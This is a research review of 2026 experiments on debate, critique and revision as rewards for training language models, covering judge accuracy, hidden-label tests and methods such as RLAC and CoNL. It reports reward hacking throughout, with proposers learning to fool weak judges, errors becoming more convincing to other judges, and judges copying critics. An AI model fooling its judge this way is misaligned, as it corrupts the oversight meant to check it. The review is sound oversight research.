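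In June 2026 the team added competition mathematics for the two Qwen pairings and the gpt-oss pairing, making eight combinations of models and tasks. Debate now beat consultancy in five of the eight. The gpt-oss pairing, which had gained nothing from debate on code, was one of the new successes, scoring 0.682 with consultancy and 0.746 with debate on mathematics. However, its judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer. Hearing the proposer's one-sided defence had made the judge less accurate, and adding the critic only brought it roughly back to where it started. Compared with showing the judge the answer alone, full debate raised the score by about 5 points or more in four of the eight combinations, and lowered it by 5 points for the smaller Qwen pairing on mathematics.

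The May results exclude mathematics because checking only the final answer can hide what happened in a debate. In one pilot, a proposer claimed that 25 students needed 300 sweets. The critic said the derivation was correct, but the answer was wrong. In another, the final answer was right, but the critic had accepted the crucial step without checking it.

A faulty answer key can also distort the results of a hidden-label test. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, debate seemed to make the judge approve 90% of the wrong programs, compared with 30% when it saw only the answer. Elasky and colleagues traced this to the benchmark, where an automated review found possible faults in 57% of the tasks. One task asked for a series of values over a range of dates, including both ends. For 1 to 10 January that means ten values, but the test accepted only nine, so it failed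 a program that had followed the instructions.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to help. First, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the answer. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better, so neither critic could help its judge much.

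This requirement is stricter than just needing checking to be easier than solving, because a critic can be much better at finding mistakes than at solving problems and still know nothing that the judge doesn't. Every debater in the study was better at checking than at solving, including those in pairings where debate failed. They solved 60% to 74% of the problems alone but correctly judged 76% to 91% of the proposed answers.

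The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's objection for itself. Among the correct verdicts on code that the team reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own check in 82% under consultancy but only 31% under debate. Once a critic had spoken, the judge tended to summarise what each side had said instead.

Both conditions held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so these data can't show whether either is enough alone. The successful pairings also contained the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because they had only five pairings. In June they put more weight on the judge's ability, suggesting that it must pass a threshold that differs between tasks. Judges below the threshold summarise the arguments, or make elementary arithmetic errors when they try to check them. This explanation fits the results, but the team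 identified the threshold after seeing which judges had succeeded. The explanation would be more convincing if it predicted the outcome for a new pairing.

The June results also make the second condition harder to believe. In May, judges in the successful pairings came within 3 points of the critic's macro-F1, which could result from careful checking or from copying. The team then found that, for the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of answers it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some gap is expected because critics make mistakes on harder questions, but the team concluded that the judge was probably accepting much of what the critic said without checking, despite instructions to verify it.

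If the judge mostly copies the critic, the reward is only as trustworthy as the critic. That does little harm when the critic is usually right and isn't rewarded for misleading the judge. But in debate training, the critic is often the same model as the proposer and is rewarded for winning. A judge that adopts the critic's opinion would then reward the strong model based on that model's own judgement, which a separate judge was supposed to prevent.

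### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model judges on factual questions about ten little-known technologies. In one example, the judge had to decide whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aviation or only supported exploratory research. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the true statement and another defended the false one, each in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the technology.

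The study collected 507 human judgements in total. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% to 48.8%). The improvement was statistically significant, but the debate group also started lower and so had more room to improve. With around 90 people in that group, a final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing between two options. The result is better evidence that people are willing to change their minds than that one person's verdict would work well as a reward.

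Combining people's verdicts worked better. When small groups voted independently after the debate, with more weight given to confident members' votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion added nothing to the gain from the debate. Counting only verdicts that people held with at least 75% confidence raised accuracy from 61.3% to 74.0%. A training program could use the same rule to skip uncertain cases, but it would then learn nothing from them.

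The model judges' results were more mixed than the title suggests. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, just short of significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the large models probably knew the facts already, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy, but a skilled liar could still mislead them. A reward also needs accurate verdicts, whether or not debate improved them. Even after its accuracy dropped, Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the human judges.

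In other runs, Carro and colleagues told the model judges what to believe about each technology. Debate moved Sonnet 4 further towards what it had been told. Its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false and rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it was true. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after being given a false belief. But the prompt asked models to speak from the assigned perspective and also to abandon it if they heard strong enough reasons, so some of them may have been role-playing.

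Adding more model judges didn't reliably help. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When panels made up only of Sonnet 4 discussed their verdicts, outnumbered members were more likely to give up a correct answer than to correct a wrong one (25.8% against 17.7% in panels of three). Kenton and colleagues average eight votes for each debate, which reduces random variation, but the votes all come from one model, so averaging can't remove a bias they share.

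The tasks probably explain part of why Carro and colleagues' results differ from Elasky and colleagues' successes. A judge can trace a program on the critic's test input or redo a step on a grid. In Carro and colleagues' debates, the judge read two short, confident statements about an unfamiliar technology and could check them only against its own memory. The debaters were also assigned sides, so every debate had a capable debater arguing for the false claim. Debates about an essay or a policy could resemble either situation, depending on whether the critic can point to something in the text.

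### Judging research proposals

For a task with no answer key, expert preference is often the best available standard. On TASTE, Baig and colleagues' benchmark of AI safety proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, while people scored an estimated 77%. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, and every other model tested was within that range.

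With more thinking, Fable 5 rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. But some of the models' mistakes came from biases that extra reasoning didn't remove. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also favoured the proposal that best answered the question it had been written for, although they had been told not to focus on this. On the 18 pairs written for the same question, hiding the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 points. A critic built from the same model might well share this preference and praise the wrong proposal.

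Baig and colleagues had each model judge alone, so they did not test whether a critic would help. They defended this choice in replies to readers, arguing that a capable reasoning model should make better use of extra computation than a scripted discussion would. One reader wondered whether debate between models would improve the judgments. Researchers could test this on their benchmark by showing the judge a critique of each proposal and checking whether its choices move closer to the experts', though with 92 pairs they could detect only a large improvement.

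The human researchers did discuss their judgements, and the results suggest when a critic could help. After the discussion, agreement with researchers outside the conversation rose only for judgements held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Across all judgements, it fell slightly, to 49%.

Baig and colleagues also sorted the reasons for disagreement. In 17% of cases somebody misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% somebody didn't know about relevant earlier work. A critic could plausibly help with those by quoting a sentence or naming a paper. Another 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. A critic can state those disagreements clearly, but the judge can't check them against anything in the proposal.

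## Does debate training improve answers when the correct ones are withheld from the reward?

More accurate verdicts on a fixed set of answers don't guarantee that training on those verdicts will produce better answers, because training changes the answers and usually the critic too. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that judges became more accurate as debaters trained, but not as consultants trained. But the debaters defended assigned answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model's own answers would improve. In 2026, researchers began testing this by letting the proposer choose its answer and checking that answer against an answer key not used in the reward.

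### Two points higher, and no collapse

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen and could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was grading a stronger one.

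When the judge saw only the solution, accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward went on rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. RLVR reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered a little under half of the gap between the judge-only baseline and RLVR:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 45\%$$

The two-point gain is modest, and debate's plateau probably matters more. The team used the answer key to locate all three peaks, picking the step with the highest validation accuracy. Without a key, a developer who sees the reward still rising will naturally keep training, and with the judge-only reward the model then gets steadily worse. With debate, training past the peak reduced accuracy only slightly. Debate's practical advantage is therefore the gap between its plateau and the baseline's accuracy when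 the developer happens to stop, which could be much more than two points.

Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern in the judge's verdicts, which they scored with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). The MCC is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. It fell steadily in the baseline but held up for much longer under debate.

To find out when the players stopped learning, the team paired proposers from one stage of training with critics from slightly earlier or later stages. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through the run, and the critic until about 25%. After that, neither consistently beat older versions of its opponent.

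It is unclear why debate stalled below RLVR. A separate experiment, in which the critic trained with the answer key on solutions from a frozen model, offers one clue. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on persuading the judge of the correct verdict. So it could learn to recognise errors but struggled to convince the judge of them, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or because the judge rarely changed its first verdict.

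The team also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which left it hardly able to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the proposer very quickly learned to fool this judge. A critique slowed this down, and a critique followed by a rebuttal slowed it further. Accuracy was lowest without a critic and highest with the rebuttal, where the proposer was nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a single critique. The weakened judge made more mistakes from the start, but its verdicts deteriorated at about the same rate as the normal judge's, so Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. This is encouraging for debate, which is meant for judges who can't solve the task alone.

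### How firm are the numbers?

The baseline figure pools three runs that differed only in random seed. The debate figure pools four runs with different word limits or prompts, and the RLVR figure comes from a single run. The 45% is sensitive to the RLVR figure. If that figure were 75.9%, the lower end of the paper's 95% interval, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap.

Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher than the baseline's. This estimate is too high, as they acknowledge, because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent. Success depends mostly on how hard the problem is, so ten attempts at each of 100 problems provide far less information than one attempt at each of 1,000.

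A more serious worry is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights. The team cut it to a quarter of the baseline's rate to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each debate batch trained the proposer. They give both as reasons why debate took longer to reach its peak. The paper reports no baseline at the reduced rate, so slower learning alone might explain why the proposer in a debate hacks the judge later. If the two effects multiply, the proposer gets roughly an eighth of the baseline's training at each step, and a baseline slowed that much might also look stable at the end of the run.

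There is some evidence against this explanation. Slower learning should delay the improvement as well as the hacking, yet debate reached a higher accuracy than the baseline ever did, with more than half of the run still to go. If debate were only a slower version of the baseline, its accuracy should have started to decline after its peak. But a lower learning rate can also change where training ends up, so this doesn't rule the explanation out. Running the baseline at a quarter of its learning rate would be a simple test. Plotting the judge's MCC against the proposer's accuracy, instead of against training steps, would also help show whether debate gets the same improvement with less damage to the judge.

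### Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

In a concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, Qwen3-30B-A3B played both proposer and critic on the harder problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B judged. The proposers trained by debate finished between the one trained on the judge's verdict alone and the one trained by RLVR. In the longer version of the debate, the proposer kept improving even though the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

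The evidence is thin because each method had only one run, with one seed, and the team had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the baseline's. When a second copy of the Qwen model judged, the methods were hard to tell apart because that judge was already almost always right. The proposer could solve most of the problems before training, which Kenton and colleagues think is why the team capped the proposer's reasoning at 768 tokens. Part of the gain may come from learning to fit a solution within that limit.

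The proposer learns even as the judge gets worse, possibly because training depends on how answers to the same question compare, though the experiment did not test this explanation. Suppose two solutions score 0.9 and 0.7. Subtracting their average gives +0.1 and −0.1. If a harsh critic lowers both scores by 0.6, to 0.3 and 0.1, the judge now rejects both solutions, but subtracting the average still gives +0.1 and −0.1, so the proposer learns the same thing.

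*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a theory of training on unreliable verdicts. In its model, $J$ is the rate at which a judge approves right answers minus the rate at which it approves wrong ones. Accuracy rises if $J$ is positive and shows no systematic change if $J$ is zero. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over. Errors that leave $J$ positive slow learning but don't change its end point. The team found the same boundary at $J = 0$ when they trained a small model to write Python programs and corrupted its rewards at random.

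The judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to $J$, as an invented example shows. The proposer's answers are right 80% of the time in every row.

| State of the judge | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | $J$ | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 80% | 0.33 |
| Swayed by a harsh critic | 40% | 10% | 0.30 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 78% | 0.08 |

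The judge in the second row is no more accurate than a coin toss, but the proposer still learns nearly as well from its rewards as before. The proposer learns almost nothing from the judge in the third row, even though that judge is much more accurate. In Rad and colleagues' model, the average advantage of a right answer over a wrong one is $J$ divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a given share of right answers, this is proportional to the MCC. So when MCC fell in DeepMind's baseline, the training signal was probably weakening, which is a worse sign than the Llama judge's falling accuracy.

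The third row resembles a result from *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, in which Zhou (2026) trained small Qwen models on school mathematics using their own verdicts as the reward. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, which kept their accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20% and $J$ fell from 0.31 to 0.06. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and kept everything else the same, the approval rate didn't inflate.

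There is also some direct evidence that wrongly rejecting good answers does little damage. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on programming tasks with deliberately corrupted test results. When 5% of wrong programs passed, the best score was about the same whether 5% or 50% of correct programs failed (0.892 and 0.896). When both error rates were 50%, so that the results carried no information, the best score was 0.781. Each setting had essentially one seed. The errors were also random, and there is no reason to expect random errors from a critic trained to win.

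The explanation no longer holds if the critic becomes so persuasive that every answer gets zero votes. The proposer then stops learning because, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out, a group of answers that all receive the same reward produces no update. The critic might also lower the scores of right answers more than those of wrong ones, for example when the right answer needs an unfamiliar argument that is easy to attack. Researchers could check this on a hidden-label test by recording throughout training how often right answers outscore wrong ones to the same question.

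### Does the critic need training?

Debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it trains both sides. If a frozen critic worked just as well, training would be simpler.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this in 2026 without training anything. It used *best-of-n selection*, which draws $n$ answers from a model and keeps the one the judge scores highest. A larger $n$ favours the judge's preferences more strongly, much as longer training would. For each question, Arcadia collected 50 answers, 50 critiques of every answer and 20 rebuttals to every critique, all written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a cost of about $500. A weaker open model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, scored each exchange. If an answer ranks $r$-th from the bottom in a pool of $N$, the probability of selecting it is

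$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

In a pool of 50 with $n=10$, this gives the answer the judge scores highest an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% under random choice. Arcadia could strengthen the critic independently by giving more weight to the critiques that lowered an answer's score most.

The 28 questions covered competitive programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Selecting answers by the judge's score alone raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points but lowered it on the programming questions. Adding a critic generally made the selections more accurate, but strengthening that critic made no significant difference on any of the three tasks. A rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs, where the proposer won more often and was right less often.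 Success on the proofs seemed to depend mostly on how long the proposer could think. Debate worked better than longer thinking on every task except the proofs, where longer thinking worked better.

"No significant difference" is a weak result with so few questions, especially since the estimates became noisier as the critic got stronger. On five of the ten programming questions, a stronger critic did help, typically by finding an input on which the program failed. In one of these, the proposer had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to reach every point in a star-shaped network. Its formula gives 6 for a centre with one point on either side. A weak critique also gave 6 but called the match accidental, and the judge still leaned towards the proposer. A stronger critique gave the answer as 4, and the judge's support for the proposer dropped to zero.

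Arcadia counts this as a successful counterexample, but the correct answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach either end and then four on average to reach the other. The judge reached the right verdict because of a calculation that was also wrong. That verdict would still have given the proposer a useful reward, but it would also have rewarded the critic for confidently asserting a false number.

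Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that it is essential to train the critic along with the proposer. In their preliminary runs, a frozen critic did about as well as no critic, or worse. Neither team tested the other's set-up, and there are several ways both results could be right.

The most likely, in my reading of the two designs, would be easy to state as a difference in sampling.

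Arcadia scored each answer by averaging the judge's verdicts over up to 50 critiques, while DeepMind's training uses only one critique per solution. If a frozen critic spots a flaw one time in five, a single critique will usually miss it, but averaging over 50 will reliably lower the flawed answer's score. This is consistent with a follow-up analysis by Arcadia, in which averaging over more critiques improved answer selection a great deal, while picking out the most damaging critiques added little, except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

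The difference could also arise because the proposer changes during training. Best-of-n selection chooses among answers that the original model already writes, so the proposer never adapts to the critic. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) argues that a fixed critic becomes less useful during training because the model stops making the mistakes the critic can find and starts making others. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) observed something similar when training agents on a simulated shopping site. A frozen critic looked strong early on, but a critic trained alongside the agent later overtook it.

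*RLAC* (2025) measured the effect more directly. Its critic names one likely fault, such as an input that would break a program, and an external tool checks whether the fault is real. Over three rounds of training, the share of tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% with a frozen critic but stayed above 39% with a trained one. However, the model trained with the frozen critic solved 92.1% of the benchmark's 164 problems, only two fewer than the model trained with the other critic, which solved 93.3%.

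On short biographies, 82.5% of the model's factual claims were correct after training with the frozen critic, against 81.7% with the trained critic, but the model reached the higher percentage by saying less. It gave 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 with the trained critic and 19.6 before any training. On a task with no answer key, a shorter, safer text could easily be mistaken for a better one. RLAC is also an easier case than debate, because a tool checks each objection, so the critic gains nothing by bluffing.

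Finally, DeepMind's frozen critics may just have been poor. Kenton and colleagues describe them only as models reached through an API and give these early runs a single sentence. A fair comparison would use a frozen copy of the starting policy to write several critiques of each solution, and train for as long as in the main experiment.

### An attempt at the prover-estimator game

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models on the prover-estimator game, in which one player divides a claim into subclaims and the other estimates how probable each one is. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided whether the final subclaims were true.

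Training changed very little. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero. The smallest prover also stayed very close to its starting model. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability of about 50%.

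Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives don't carry over to the way language models learn. Their evidence doesn't support their further claim that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale. They list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the study's limitations. They also updated the prover only once every five iterations, or about 20 times in a run of 100, so it hardly changed and couldn't show where the incentives lead. The theory assumes that the prover can divide a claim sensibly, which this one couldn't yet do, so it is hard to attribute the failure to the game.

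The experiment does show that the theory leaves out a difficult first stage, which is getting the estimator to give good probabilities. The estimator didn't learn to do this even though it was trained directly on the stronger models' labels for subclaims, which is more help than the theoretical game provides. Guan and Hou suggest training it on a curated set of subclaims first and introducing the prover afterwards.

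### What carries over to tasks without an answer

The judge-only reward would probably also fail on tasks without a checker. Kenton and colleagues saw it fail in every set-up they tried, even in mathematics, where the judge can redo the calculation. A judge of essays has less evidence to go on. They also found that judge rewards transferred to new problems better than answer-key rewards, and that hacking began sooner when they trained on a fifth of the data. Their explanation is that a trick for fooling the judge works on almost any question, while a mathematical skill helps only with some. If so, a model could learn a trick from a few exploitable prompts in a set of writing tasks and use it on the rest.

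It is less certain that debate would prevent this, partly because the team needed the answer key to get debate working. Without the word limit on critiques, the proposer's accuracy collapsed, but a developer without the key would have seen only that the critic was winning. The critic also won more and more often in the Qwen experiment, where accuracy rose. The developers therefore could not have told from the rewards alone whether accuracy was rising or falling.

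Zhou's results suggest caution about the DeepMind team's idea of using a stronger, held-out judge in place of the missing answer key. After training, a judge 3.5 times the size of the policy approved 77% of its wrong answers, up from 57% before. Even a panel of three models from different developers, which approved an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 55% of the wrong ones. The panel included the judge used in training, but the other two members, like the larger judge, were not used in training, and each approved more wrong answers than before. The policy's errors had therefore become more convincing to other language models too, and a held-out judge's scores would have shown progress when there was none. The larger judge was still small by current standards, and a much stronger one might do better.

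Zhou remedied this by making the judge commit to its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. The judge then approved 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when its instructions only told it to recompute the solution. When used as a training reward, this method kept false approvals at zero. For school mathematics it may well be simpler and better than debate. But it requires one right answer that the judge can find for itself. A judge could write its own essay before reading the model's, but two good essays needn't resemble each other, so the judge couldn't tell from a mismatch which was worse.

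## How do critique and revision become a reward, and what did the trained models gain?

In critique and revision, the critic's job is to help the proposer improve the draft, whereas a critic in a debate has no reason to say how the answer could be better. Critique and revision might suit essays and reports better than debate does, because the judge only has to compare two drafts.

### Constitutional AI

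Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known early version in 2022. They wanted an assistant that wouldn't help with harmful requests, without paying people to label thousands of harmful replies, so they wrote 16 short principles and had a model apply them.

The first stage started with a model trained only to be helpful. The team gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, then asked it to point out what was wrong with its reply according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. The model repeated the critique and rewrite up to four times for each prompt. The team then fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten replies, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

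In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each prompt, and another model chose the one that better fitted a principle. Those choices trained a preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The critiques produced examples for the model to imitate, but were not themselves used as a reward.

Crowdworkers then chatted with pairs of models and picked the better reply. They found the new model about as helpful as Anthropic's earlier models, which had learned from human labels of harm, but less harmful. Their instructions were to prefer an engaged reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, which suited a model trained to explain its refusals. With too much training, the model added stock reassurances to most of its replies to harmful prompts, a mild case of reward hacking.

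The critiques may have contributed little to the improvement. Bai and colleagues found that many were inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten replies were still usually less harmful. When they asked for a better reply without a critique, small models did worse but the largest did about as well, perhaps because a strong model told to remove harmful content can find it without a critique.

Anthropic later used the method for its Claude models, and other researchers applied the critique-and-revision loop to mathematics, code and writing, where prompted critics did less well. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Critique-RL* that most of these systems relied on an outside check to tell the critic which answers were wrong, and often stopped improving without it. More recent work therefore trains the critic too, which requires a way to judge whether a critique is good.

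### Objections that a tool can check

*RLAC* lets a tool, the validator, settle whether the output fails the requirement that the critic names. Suppose a biography is acceptable only if every claim in it is true. Checking all the claims is expensive, and for a program there are endless inputs to test. But an output that meets its hardest requirement meets all the others too, so it is enough to check the one most likely to fail. The training objective is

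$$\max_{\text{proposer}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[R(s,a,c)]$$

where $s$ is the prompt, $a$ the output and $c$ the requirement that the critic names. $R$ is 1 if the validator finds that the output meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The proposer tries to make this average high and the critic tries to make it low.

For biographies, the critic picks a sentence and states the false claim in at most eight words. The validator first confirms that the sentence contains the claim, so that the critic can't win by inventing one, and then looks the claim up in Wikipedia. The proposer writes ten biographies of each person. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) then trains the proposer on pairs of passing and failing biographies, making it more likely to write ones like those that passed. The critic learns the same way from pairs of confirmed and unconfirmed objections.

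A perfect critic would provide a poor training reward here. Before training, an eight-sentence biography contained about 12 false claims out of 34, and after training about 3 out of 27. A perfect critic would fail both, so the proposer would get no reward for improving. A critic that picked a claim at random would fail the first 35% of the time and the second 11% of the time, so the improvement would be rewarded. The researchers had a similar problem when choosing how many objections to check. If they check too many, few outputs pass every check, which leaves fewer pairs to learn from.

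The team trained on 120 people and tested on 50 others. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

| Training | True claims per biography | False claims | Share true | Checks used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | none |
| Scores from a general reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | none |
| Every claim checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

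RLAC's clearest gain is that it needs far fewer checks. Checking every claim took nearly six times as many, with almost the same accuracy and slightly more true claims. With a smaller model and three repeat runs, RLAC's lead in accuracy was somewhat larger (83.1% against 79.3%). On descriptions of medical conditions, which were already 90.9% accurate, RLAC reached 95.5%, compared with 94.5% for checking every claim.

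These percentages come from FactScore, a program that splits a text into single claims and compares each with Wikipedia. The validator used FactScore's fact-checking step during training, so the test is prone to the same errors. For example, if the checker tends to accept vague claims, a proposer that learned to be vague would look more accurate in both training and the test. An independent fact-checker would have provided stronger evidence.

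For programming tasks, the validator runs the critic's test input through both the proposer's program and a reference program and compares the outputs. In one task, the proposer had to write a function to resize a drawing. Its function changed the size but erased the drawing. The untrained critic tested it on an empty canvas, which had no drawing to erase. After training, the critic used a filled two-by-two canvas and exposed the bug.

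RLAC raised the average score across nine programming benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6 for a model already tuned to follow instructions. Ordinary training against a fixed set of tests reached 55.9. RLAC's 0.7-point lead is slight, and there were no repeat runs, but ordinary training used about 11 times as many problems and 40 times as many test runs.

RLAC's success depends on the validator. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of true claims ended slightly lower than it started. The method therefore suits tasks where nobody can list all the requirements in advance but a tool can check any particular one. Many useful tasks have this kind of partial checker. For example, a tool can look up the citations in a research report or redo the sums in a business plan.

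The paper predicts that the method will extend to stories and scientific writing, but it reports no tests on either. If a critic objects that a story's ending is unearned, no tool can confirm the objection. A judge model would have to assess it, and the critic could then be rewarded for a persuasive but false objection.

### Rewarding critics when other answers improve

Sui and Hooi (2026), in *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, did without the validator. In their method, CoNL, several copies of one model discuss each problem, usually four. Each copy has a different persona, such as a strict formalist or a skeptic, so that they don't all make the same mistakes. The discussion has four steps:

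1. Each agent writes a solution on its own.
2. Each agent compares pairs of solutions without seeing the others' comparisons, and criticises the solutions it has compared.
3. Each agent revises its own solution, or defends it, after reading the criticisms.
4. Each agent compares the revised solutions.

The comparisons often conflict, so a standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns them into one score per solution. It looks for scores $V$ that best explain the comparisons, assuming that solution $a$ beats solution $b$ with probability

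$$\frac{e^{V_a}}{e^{V_a}+e^{V_b}}$$

Each solution gets a score before the criticism and another after the revision. The *diagnostic reward* for agent $i$ adds up the improvements in the solutions it criticised, written $T_i$:

$$r_{\text{diag}}(i)=\sum_{k\in T_i}\max\left(0,\;V_k^{\text{final}}-V_k^{\text{init}}\right)$$

In one discussion, an agent noticed a counting error in another agent's solution. The other agent fixed it, and the solution's score rose from 0.43 to 0.71, so the critic earned 0.71 − 0.43 = 0.28. In another discussion, an agent used a bad argument to criticize a correct proof, and the proof's score fell from 0.82 to 0.80. That critic earned 0 because the difference was negative.

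Training applies this reward only to the text of the critiques. The reward for a solution is its final score, and the reward for a final comparison is higher when it agrees with the majority. First comparisons get no reward, because an agent could otherwise mark every solution down at the start and be rewarded later for the apparent improvement.

The diagnostic reward doesn't show whose criticism led to the improvement. If three agents had commented on the solution with the counting error and only one had spotted it, all three would have received 0.28. The scores are also relative. If all four solutions improve equally, the results of the comparisons may not change, and the critics get no reward for good advice. Over many discussions, useful critics should still receive more reward on average, but the signal is noisier than you would expect from the formula.

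Sui and Hooi tested CoNL on mathematics, science and programming. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Qwen3-8B trained with CoNL scored 76.5%. A comparison model that held the same four-step discussions but was rewarded for matching the majority's final answer scored 69.8%. The difference is about two of the exam's 30 problems, averaged over three runs. CoNL also beat this comparison in 22 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, which is more convincing than any single score.

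The reward for improving other solutions seems to matter. Without it, the score on the 2025 examination fell from 73.5% to 68.2%, and the group became noticeably worse at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones.

After training, discussion corrected 82.4% of initially wrong solutions on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and damaged 3.1% of the right ones. On the 2025 examination, it corrected 41.2% and damaged 9.4%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many solutions were right to begin with. At the examination's rates, discussion does more good than harm as long as fewer than about 81% of first drafts are correct:

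$$\frac{41.2}{41.2+9.4}\approx 0.81$$

A stronger model could pass that point, and then routine revision would make its answers worse. Sui and Hooi give these rates only for the trained model, so their paper doesn't show how much training improved the rates.

Despite its name, CoNL has been tested only on tasks with known answers. The researchers hid those answers from the model during training, but they trained it on problems from the same benchmarks they used for testing. The results show that a model can improve on a set of problems by discussing them, without being told the answers. They are weaker evidence that it would improve on problems it hasn't discussed.

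The 76.5% is also the accuracy of a group rather than of a model working alone. For each problem, four agents held the full discussion, and the researchers graded the solution that the group ranked highest. A single attempt by the untrained model scored 60.0%, and untrained agents reached 64.5% just by debating, so part of the advantage over that single attempt comes from the extra work at answering time.

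Sui and Hooi argue that training can start because capable models already tend to rank better solutions higher. Applying the method to essays would require assuming that models also tend to rank better essays higher. The assumption is plausible for mathematics, where a wrong step is wrong for every agent, but four copies of one model may all favor the same kind of prose. If they rank ornate writing higher, a critic that recommends more ornament will raise the scores and earn its reward.

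### Feedback that the proposer can use

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, published in August 2026, does train on open-ended writing. It starts from the observation that a good critique is useless to a proposer that can't act on it.

The researchers had an 8-billion-parameter proposer revise the same drafts using critiques from either an 8-billion-parameter critic or a 32-billion-parameter one. A judge rated the larger critic's critiques slightly higher, but the proposer followed them less closely and its revisions improved only a little more. Using a larger proposer with the same critiques helped much more.

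For one draft, a martial-arts story, the smaller critic suggested adding a former rival and giving the mentor a bigger role, and the proposer did both. The larger critic suggested reworking the symbolism, the villain's motives, the climax and the ending together. The judge scored the larger critic's critique higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the proposer made only scattered parts of the suggested changes. The proposer scored 3.50 out of 10 for following that critique and 8.75 for following the simpler one.

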